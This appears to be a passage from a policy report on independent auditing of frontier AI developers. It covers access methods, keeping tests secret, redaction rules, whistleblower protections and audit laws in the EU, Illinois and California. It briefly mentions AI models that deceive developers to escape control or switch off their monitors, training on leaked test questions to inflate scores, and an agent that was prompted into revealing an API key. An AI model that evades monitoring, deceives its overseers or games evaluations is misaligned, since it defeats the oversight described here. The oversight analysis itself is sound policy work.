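The company can instead lend the auditor a laptop that blocks copying and records everything the auditor does. The auditor can then work for months without occupying a guarded room, but still has to trust that the files are complete and that the company will not misuse the record. For example, if the auditor searches for "monitor disabled", managers could know within a day what the auditor suspects. The contract could allow only a small security team to read the record, and only to look for theft.

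#### Tests run by the company's staff

The auditor may have no direct access to the most sensitive material. Instead, it writes a test and sends it to the company, whose staff check that the code will not reveal secrets, run it and return the results. Bucknall and colleagues describe a proposed system in which the company must see and approve all the auditor's code.

The auditor has to trust the staff to run the test unchanged, on the right model, and to return every result. It could watch some of the runs or ask for surprise repeats. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures to check that the tested model is the one in use. An auditor could put the same questions to the tested model and the public product many times and compare the patterns of answers. A large difference would suggest a swap, but a small change to the model might not show up. The auditor also couldn't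 use this comparison to check models that the company uses only internally.

A company can pass a test with a product that behaves differently in use. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and the cars polluted more at other times. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model.

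#### Secure hardware and cryptography

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner see inside. In principle, an audit could work as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program and on which results it may release.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, which both sides check.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends its questions the same way.
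4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The enclave hides the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Both have to trust the chip's maker. The auditor also has to trust that the developer loaded the model it actually uses, because the test would run just as well on a harmless substitute. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. An early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only standard sets of questions and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

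Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of a model and proves that the model with that fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. If the developer later attached such proofs to its public product, customers could check that the product matched the tested model. But the proofs don't cover models the developer never fingerprinted. In the two proposals that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the developer can also see everything the auditor does.

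#### Dividing the work

A company can also split its secrets among several auditors, so that no one person could leak everything. But then no auditor sees the whole system, and each may approve a part that is dangerous in combination with the others. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system read and summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to see. METR has encountered credulous AI analysts, which is a reason for caution, and the auditor would also have to check that the company had not influenced the AI reader.

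### Hiding the test from the company

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives safe answers to 60 per cent of an auditor's questions. If the developer records the questions and trains the next version on them, the score might rise to 95 per cent while the model's answers to other questions stay as unsafe as before. A leak could also harm the public, since questions about hacking or weapons may contain dangerous information.

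Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy and define it with sets. Let P be what one side wants to keep private and R what it needs to learn from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, and the reverse:

P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and protecting the owner's secrets, and the easiest way to get this is to watch the evaluation, even though the owner may have no interest in the questions themselves. When an evaluator sends questions through the company's own interface, the company can record all of them. Some companies promise certain customers that they will not keep such data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this, and they know of no cryptographic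 method that would prove it. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test tried to limit this exposure by giving OpenAI's o3 a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping another set fully hidden.

A neutral third party could see both sides' secrets, run the test and share only the results. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the developer would have to give up some control.

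Letting the company watch may make an audit more effective. After METR's predecessor examined an early Claude model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving the evaluator more access or information would often help just as much without reducing its independence. Alternatively, the evaluator could run its tests in private, then show the company its methods, ask what the tests missed, and use new questions next time.

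### The auditor's own security

An auditor that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves, who could steal several companies' secrets from one place. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that it had experienced two notable security incidents earlier that year.

In March, attackers stole a METR API key, a kind of password that lets software use a developer's models. METR thinks they had searched newly registered websites for terms connected with AI agents, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. They prompted an agent on the site they found to reveal the key and gave themselves a lasting way back into the system. Over three weeks, they used METR credits worth about $600,000 commercially. METR did not notice because its own experiments regularly use models that heavily. A developer had given METR the credits, Infosecurity Magazine's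 *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reported, so METR did not lose that much money.

In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems. METR investigated both incidents with security consultants and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The stolen key worked only for public models, which suggests that METR's more sensitive access was separate.

The March theft still combined two of the dangers that Hurel and colleagues list, stolen credentials and persistent access. A key that expired after a few days, or an alarm for use outside planned experiments, would probably have limited the theft. Developers can reasonably ask for such precautions before they share an unreleased model. They should hold themselves to the same standard, since Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

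### Access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading developers had promised outsiders much more access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. Access only gives an auditor the chance to find something. A reader learns more from a clean report the more likely the auditor was to find any problem that existed.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is hiding bad behaviour. An auditor with full access examines it, using a method that never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing. If the method would catch the behaviour nine times out of ten, the reader should now put the chance at about 9 per cent. With a method that would catch it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 47 per cent, even though the auditor had the same access. The lie detectors in Goyal and colleagues' study had full access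 to the models' internal layers but still did poorly on unfamiliar lies.

An auditor can also apply a good method to the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known model and misses a riskier one. For its access to produce evidence, an auditor has to state which claim it tested, on which version, and how likely its method was to reveal a problem if the claim was false. It can estimate that likelihood by planting known problems in a test model and counting how many its method finds.

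A company's refusal to give auditors access can also be evidence of a problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields. If companies with a serious problem refuse 60 per cent of the time and other companies 20 per cent, a reader who thought a serious problem 50 per cent likely should raise that estimate to 75 per cent after a refusal. A company may refuse only to protect valuable secrets, but that explanation is less convincing if the auditor had offered to read the files in a guarded room and leave without a copy.

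## What auditors may publish and who can withhold it

An auditor's finding must clear a secrecy agreement and the company's review before the public can read it, and it can lose detail at each step. In an invented example, a developer has an alarm that should warn staff when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. An auditor learns from the company's records that the alarm did not work for 19 days. An engineer told her manager on the fourth day, but the manager released a new model anyway. The records also identify the cause, a software flaw that nobody has fixed.

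Suppose an auditor finds that an alarm failed at an AI company, and that a manager knew about the fault and went ahead anyway. The agreement the auditor signed before starting work makes these findings confidential. The auditor drafts a report and sends it to the company. The company shows that the draft misstates the length of the failure, which was 17 days, and adds that a second alarm was working throughout. The auditor corrects the number and prints the company's reply. The company then asks for three cuts: the flaw, because hackers could use it; the engineer's name, to protect her privacy; and the manager's decision, because internal discussions are confidential. The auditor accepts the first two cuts and disputes the third. The public will read about a technical fault either way, but will learn that the manager knew about it only if the auditor wins.

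Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct errors and respond to draft conclusions. They also want auditors to record a company's objections and how the auditors handled them, so that readers can tell whether the auditors corrected a mistake or softened a finding.

### Secrecy agreements

A secrecy agreement defines what is confidential, who may see it and how long it must stay secret. If the agreement has no end date and no exceptions, the auditor in the example can never mention the alarm, even if the company cancels the audit halfway through.

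The agreement may also keep the audit itself secret. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, and that sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret. This secrecy lets a company choose which results to publish. Suppose three auditors independently examine the same system, and each has a 40 per cent chance of missing a serious fault. If the company can withhold the reports it dislikes, it has a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, and leading medical journals responded by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. AI auditors could likewise announce each audit when it starts. Brundage and colleagues accept that details of an audit's scope may have to stay private, but think that readers need to know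 who did the work, when, why and how.

METR (2026) described its confidentiality policy in February. The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". It covers developers' models as well as METR's funding and relationships with developers. When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on that model may see its answers. Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab".

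New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a public prediction market. Even denying that METR has access to one model can help a listener work out by elimination which models it does have access to. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

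The policy also limits what staff may say about AI companies. They can point out that a named company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. They should not say, except in an official communication, that no company has a model close to doing a certain task, because listeners would assume the remark drew on private knowledge. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents some of the people who know most about unreleased models from casually correcting public misunderstandings about them. They have to share what they know through METR's official publications, and the rules for those depend on each agreement with a developer, not on METR's internal policy.

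Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's reason is that these designs have a high risk of leaking. But a model's design can determine how much of its reasoning it writes down, and many safety checks depend on reading that reasoning. METR can test whether today's models are easy to monitor, but without seeing the designs, it will have trouble predicting whether the next ones will be.

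### Who decides what to cut

Contracts can settle disputes over redactions in several ways. The table applies five possible rules to the manager's decision in the example:

| Rule | What happens to the finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company veto | The company can block the sentence or the whole report | Readers may never learn that the audit took place |
| Listed grounds | It stays in unless the company can connect it to a ground such as security or privacy | The company judges its own case if nobody checks |
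| Time limit | It comes out after a fixed delay | It may come out too late to affect the release |
| Neutral arbiter | Someone outside both organisations reads the passage and decides | The arbiter needs expertise and access to the secrets |
| Layered report | The board or a regulator reads it now, and the public gets a shorter version | The public depends on the first readers to act |

A company with a veto may rarely use it, as METR's experience with Anthropic suggests. But an auditor who knows about the veto may leave out a sentence that could lead the company to block the whole report, and a record of redactions would not show the omission. An evaluator's freedom to publish can also vary between developers. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5, but its terms with Anthropic require the company's approval to publish.

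Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency can withhold records only under nine listed exemptions, which cover things like trade secrets and personal privacy. It has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, and it normally has to mark how much it removed and which exemption it relied on. The process can take years, but if the requester sues, the agency usually has to justify each cut to a judge, who can read the documents in private.

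A contract with an AI auditor could borrow most of this. In the example, "internal discussions" would not be on the list, so the manager's decision would stay in the report. The requirement to separate what is secret would also help when only part of a fact is secret. If the exact failure rate of a safeguard would help attackers, the auditor might publish a range.

A time limit on withholding findings works well for flaws that the company can fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry. A time limit doesn't suit instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, because publishing them would be just as harmful after 90 days.

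Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disagreements over redactions to arbitration or, once one exists, to a standard-setting body for auditors. The company would gain from delay if the disputed passage stayed secret until a ruling. Publishing it automatically after, say, two weeks would give the company a reason to cooperate, though the contract would need an exception for details that could get someone killed. Transluce's disputes with OpenAI go to OpenAI's executives and a board committee, which may settle them quickly but is not neutral arbitration.

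These rules can be combined. For example, a company might have to cite one of the listed grounds for each redaction. Each redaction would expire after a set time unless an arbiter renewed it, and the board would read the full text from the start.

#### Full text for some, a summary for others

Brundage and colleagues propose a layered system in which the board, the relevant executives and sometimes a regulator get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies might get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of what the auditor examined, what it concluded and how much confidence those conclusions deserve. If the company writes the summary, the auditor could attach a statement that the summary is fair.

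The version for employees may be the most useful addition, since they can spot false statements that an outsider would miss. In the example, the engineer would notice if the report left out her warning. But she would need to know that a longer version exists, and have someone she could safely tell.

Layering also assumes that the people who read the full text will act on it. A board that approved the release has reasons to keep quiet about alarming findings. A regulator is more independent but will usually have confidentiality duties. The public summary should therefore state whether the full report recommended any urgent action, and be updated later to say whether the company took it, which would reveal very little about the technology.

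### What a reader should infer from a redaction

A reader cannot see what a redaction covers, but can ask how often companies redact when they have something bad to hide and how often they redact when they don't. In an invented example, 20 of 100 audits contain a serious adverse finding, and companies redact 90 per cent of those 20 and 30 per cent of the other 80. For simplicity, the example assumes that a redaction always hides whether there was a serious finding.

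If 20 of 100 reports contain a serious finding, and the company redacts 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest, 18 redacted reports will have a serious finding and 24 will not. A redacted report therefore has an 18 in 42 chance, or about 43 per cent, of hiding a serious finding, compared with 20 per cent before the reader saw the redaction. If the company instead redacted 30 per cent of both groups, six redacted reports would have a serious finding and 24 would not. The chance would stay at 20 per cent, so the reader would learn nothing from the redaction.

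A list of permitted grounds for redaction can move a company from the first pattern towards the second. If 30 per cent of reports contain something that deserves protection, the company had good reason to redact about six of the 20 reports with a serious finding. It redacted 18, so it presumably redacted the other 12 because they were embarrassing, which a strictly enforced list would prevent.

| Rule | Serious findings that readers see | Reports with a visible cut | Chance that a visible cut hides a serious finding |
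|---|---|---|---|
| The company cuts what it likes and marks the cuts | 2 of 20 | 42 | 43% |
| The company cuts what it likes and hides the cuts | 2 of 20 | 0 | Readers see no cuts |
| The company cuts only on enforced grounds and marks the cuts | 14 of 20 | 30 | 20% |

The middle row shows why companies should have to mark their cuts. When they do, a reader can trust that a report with no marks and no serious finding is complete. When they don't, 98 of the 100 reports look clean, but 18 of those had a serious finding cut. Readers can't tell which 18, so they have to assume an 18 per cent chance that any clean-looking report is missing a serious finding, even if the company cut nothing.

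Honest companies should want these rules too. Under the first rule, 24 of the 42 redacted reports hide nothing serious, but a sensible reader will still suspect them, because a company protecting a real trade secret cannot show that it isn't protecting a manager.

An auditor can tell readers whether a redaction matters. At the top of its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. For a reader who trusts METR, that statement is more informative than a redaction rate. But METR judged what was important, and the statement covers only its conclusions on the questions it was allowed to ask, so it does not rule out that OpenAI hid other information about the incident.

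Nobody outside the companies and their auditors knows the real redaction rates, so readers cannot do this calculation for an actual developer. A body with access to the full reports could estimate the rates by comparing a random sample of them with the public versions, then publish the totals without revealing what was redacted.

### When secrecy is justified

Developers' case for secrecy is strongest for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall a dangerous method once it is online. If a company withholds a passage out of excessive caution, an arbiter can still release it later.

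The case for protecting commercial secrets is weaker but still reasonable. A developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars finding a better way to train models, and a rival could learn the main idea from one paragraph in an audit report. The developer would then have good reason to show the next auditor less. Anthropic argues that helping rivals speed up is itself dangerous. Companies could use that argument to hide almost anything about their progress, so an arbiter should ask how much a passage would help a competent rival.

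Rivals may also be able to work out secrets by combining a harmless fact in one report with a job advertisement and a conference talk, which is why METR's staff avoid even confirming what they don't have. Redaction labels can reveal secrets too, since competitors who see a cut marked "new architecture" learn that the company has one. Public labels may therefore have to be broad, such as "trade secret", with a fuller explanation for the arbiter.

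Auditors can often publish the effect of a technique without describing the technique. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, the public needs to know how much misbehaviour the company's monitors now miss, but not how the design works. A company that withholds the effect as well is protecting something besides its engineering.

### Employees as sources

Auditors rely on employees to tell them what the records leave out. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

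The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and Hindustan Times reports that its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation, was the leaker, and wanted to see the researchers' messages to him on the encrypted app Signal. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

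On 1 October OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Eight days later it said that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It has not published its evidence because, it says, it generally keeps employment matters private. It said that Signal was not an approved tool, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

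The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny being the source of the leak in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they believe their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. Korbak worked with METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such investigations. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that humans cannot monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

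Wang, by contrast, says that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access so she could help with recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI said that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot fairly publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves. Both accounts could be partly true if someone used an unapproved app to do work that managers had approved. It is normal for a company to investigate a leak of valuable designs.

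The effect on other employees depends mostly on whether they can tell which actions got the three fired, and less on who is right. If they can't tell, many will avoid auditors to be safe. Wang said on X that she was worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The letter includes a request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

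The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The embedded assessments that month came with clearer but strict rules on contact with staff. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it. Employees now have a better idea of what is allowed, but less freedom to talk privately.

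#### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report wrongdoing to the authorities or to someone inside their organisation. Private auditors fit neither description well.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

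In the invented example, the Act could protect the engineer for warning her manager, if the broken alarm was dangerous enough, but it would not clearly protect her for telling the auditor the same thing. The Act also does little to protect an employee in Korbak's position, whose job was to answer METR's questions rather than to report a danger. He might have other claims under employment law, but a private company in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason.

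Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to an auditor unless the auditor works for a government. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors' staff, but it also focuses on reports within an organisation or to the authorities, and it protects public disclosures only under certain conditions.

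Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to employees who give information to accredited auditors. Until then, a contract can provide some of that protection. In it, the developer could promise not to punish anyone for giving the auditor truthful information about the audit's subject, list the topics that are off limits and name the messaging tools that staff may use. Employees would need to be able to enforce this promise themselves, since an auditor that hopes to be hired again may not want to sue on their behalf. Even then, an employee who thinks the company has broken the law would be safer telling the authorities as well.

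### The fear of court

A candid audit report can help people who sue the company. In the example, the manager's decision proves that the company knew about the danger, so a court could treat the accident as negligence. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is public, so California's lawyers can use it to find witnesses and records for the state's suit against OpenAI, even if a judge wouldn't admit the report itself as evidence.

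Companies can try to keep a report out of court by claiming legal privilege. American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and gives separate, weaker protection to documents prepared for a lawsuit. A company may therefore have its law firm hire the investigator, who then reports to the lawyers. The underlying facts are not privileged, so a court could still order the company to produce an alarm's records, for example, and make an engineer answer questions about it. But the engineer's statement to the investigator might stay secret.

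Hiring the investigator through a law firm does not always keep the report confidential. After hackers stole data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a court ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and would probably have ordered much the same report without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

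After hackers stole its customers' card details in 2013, the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for the payment card companies and another to help its lawyers. In 2015 a court let it keep most of the second one secret. A developer could copy this arrangement, but it might confine the awkward questions to the secret investigation. The auditor running the public one would need to know that the secret one existed and say so in its report.

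Privilege is poorly suited to external audits because a company normally loses it by showing the document to outsiders, so a report written for the public cannot be privileged. Layered reports have a related problem, since most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that a company cannot share a privileged document with a regulator and still withhold it from people who sue. A company might therefore refuse to show a regulator the full report even if it trusted the regulator. Congress has let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, and it could do the same for AI developers.

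Some states have gone beyond protecting what is already privileged. Oregon passed a law in 1993 that made companies' own environmental audit reports privileged, and other states followed. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed such laws and instead offers a safe harbour to companies that report a violation within 21 days and correct it. A safe harbour suits AI better than privilege does, because the facts stay available to people who may have been harmed. Those people can still sue, so some companies will prefer not to know about their own violations. But the law can protect a lawyer's advice on what a broken alarm might cost the company without also protecting the fact that a manager knew about the alarm.

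## Audits and investigations required by law

METR, Apollo and Transluce all needed a developer's consent to begin, and developers used this to shape the terms. A legislature can make an audit compulsory, but it then has to decide who does the work, what the auditors can demand and who reads the full result, which a contract would otherwise settle.

### Public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regulated fields to see when a government body does the auditing and when it leaves this to private firms. Eight are American, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

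An audit can be divided into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly judges the auditors.

Public bodies tended to do more of the work where four things were high: the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market. Where criticality is low, Stein and colleagues recommend choosing whoever has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the job efficiently.

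For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks, especially when the tests require access to the model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and tests that only involve sending the model questions.

To compare the fields, the researchers scored each on seven factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and averaged the scores. They also estimated how many public auditors each field would have if it were the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion:

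| Field | Average score | Public auditors, scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.29 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | Hundreds, if criticality stays high |

The range for AI runs from below the power grid to above nuclear plants. The recommendation therefore depends on how dangerous the reader already thinks AI is. Events since 2024 support the upper half of the range. The Hugging Face attack harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test, and METR's investigation showed how much work it takes to check even one incident.

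The study also describes who conducts the audits but does not measure whether they work, so its comparison cannot show whether nuclear regulators are right to inspect plants themselves.

### How the powers are divided

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have chosen quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who picks the auditor | What the law can compel | Who reads the full result |
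|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | Documents, answers, access to the model and its source code | The Commission |
| External evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice | A developer that signed the Code | The developer | Nothing directly, because the Code is voluntary | The developer and its evaluator |
| Yearly audit in Illinois, from 2028 | The developer, because the law requires it | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer and its auditor |
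| Audit by a state-approved organisation in California | Anyone who wants one | The client | Nothing | Whoever the contract names |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The agency | The agency uses its own staff | Documents, written answers and testimony | The agency |
| California's suit against OpenAI | The state's attorney general | Each side hires its own experts | Records and sworn testimony | Nobody writes a single report |

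### The European Union

The AI Act puts the Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects, for example, that a model on sale in Europe can switch off the software that monitors it. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand the developer's documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

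No private evaluator has enforcement powers comparable to the European Commission's. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model or take it off the European market.

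This design comes closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend. The Commission can act without a request, as a proactive unit does, or in response to an alert. But an alert does not oblige it to act, and an understaffed AI Office could leave the power unused.

The provisions on requesting information and evaluating models also do not mention interviewing staff or visiting offices. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, gives the Commission both powers. Without the right to question engineers, an AI evaluator with the source code could work out what a monitor does but might not learn why a manager switched it off.

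The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could demand access to an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Officials and their appointed experts must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties should make developers more willing to cooperate. However, the Act does not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, so the public may learn of one only if it leads to a fine or an order.

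#### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators for their most capable models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

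The second exception is sensible when so few people can do the work, but a developer could exploit it. If the developer offered four days of access and kept a veto over publication, good evaluators might refuse, and the developer could report that its search had failed. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms the developer offered.

### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

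The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

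The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The Act sets no deadline for finishing, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

#### What the audit covers

Most of the audit checks a company against a framework that the company wrote itself, so it has the same weakness as any compliance review. But the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so an auditor has reason to check whether the company's public safety claims are true. If a developer told the public that its staff had unanimously judged a model safe, and the auditor found a miscounted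 survey like the one METR uncovered at Anthropic, the false claim could be a deviation to report.

The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Developers must send summaries of these risks to the state, normally every three months. The Illinois law is clearer on this point than the European one.

The duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the law, and it is unclear whether the required audit covers it. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack physically hurt nobody, so it would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher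 catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack meets that test, and the dispute could last well beyond the reporting deadline.

#### Who pays and who checks

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not tie the fee to the result, and neither party may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it covers free computing credits or a commercial partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic.

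The Act does not require a company to change auditors periodically, or require anyone to re-check a sample of the auditor's work. The old system in Gujarat limited how long an audit firm could keep the same client, but auditors still routinely filed false reports. An Illinois auditor that wants its contract renewed will have much the same incentive to be lenient. Its report can also expose the client to a penalty, because the law requires a company to follow its own framework.

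The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of revenue, whereas the European maximum would be 3 per cent, or $600 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost less than the maximum penalty, so a company has little reason to refuse the audit altogether. The greater danger is that it buys the least thorough audit that qualifies. The Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors have hardly any yet.

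#### The unredacted report

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. But the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not name anyone to settle disputes over what the auditor reasonably needs.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. In the invented case of the broken alarm, the company could redact details of the software flaw that hackers might use, but the manager's decision to release the model anyway does not fit any of the permitted grounds.

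The state also receives the redacted copy, and if officials ask for access to the report, the company can apply the same redactions. An attorney general who suspects that a company has labelled an embarrassing fact a trade secret would therefore have to prove it without a routine right to read the redacted passage.

The Digital Services Act handles redactions better. Large platforms also choose and pay the auditors who conduct their yearly audits, and they can remove confidential material from the public version, but they must send regulators the complete report with their reasons for each removal. Illinois could adopt the same rule with little extra work, since its Act already exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests.

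### California and New York

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" by the start of 2028. The agency will consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from clients, and it must create procedures for suspending those that mislead it or let their cybersecurity lapse. The law does not require developers to hire these organisations, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

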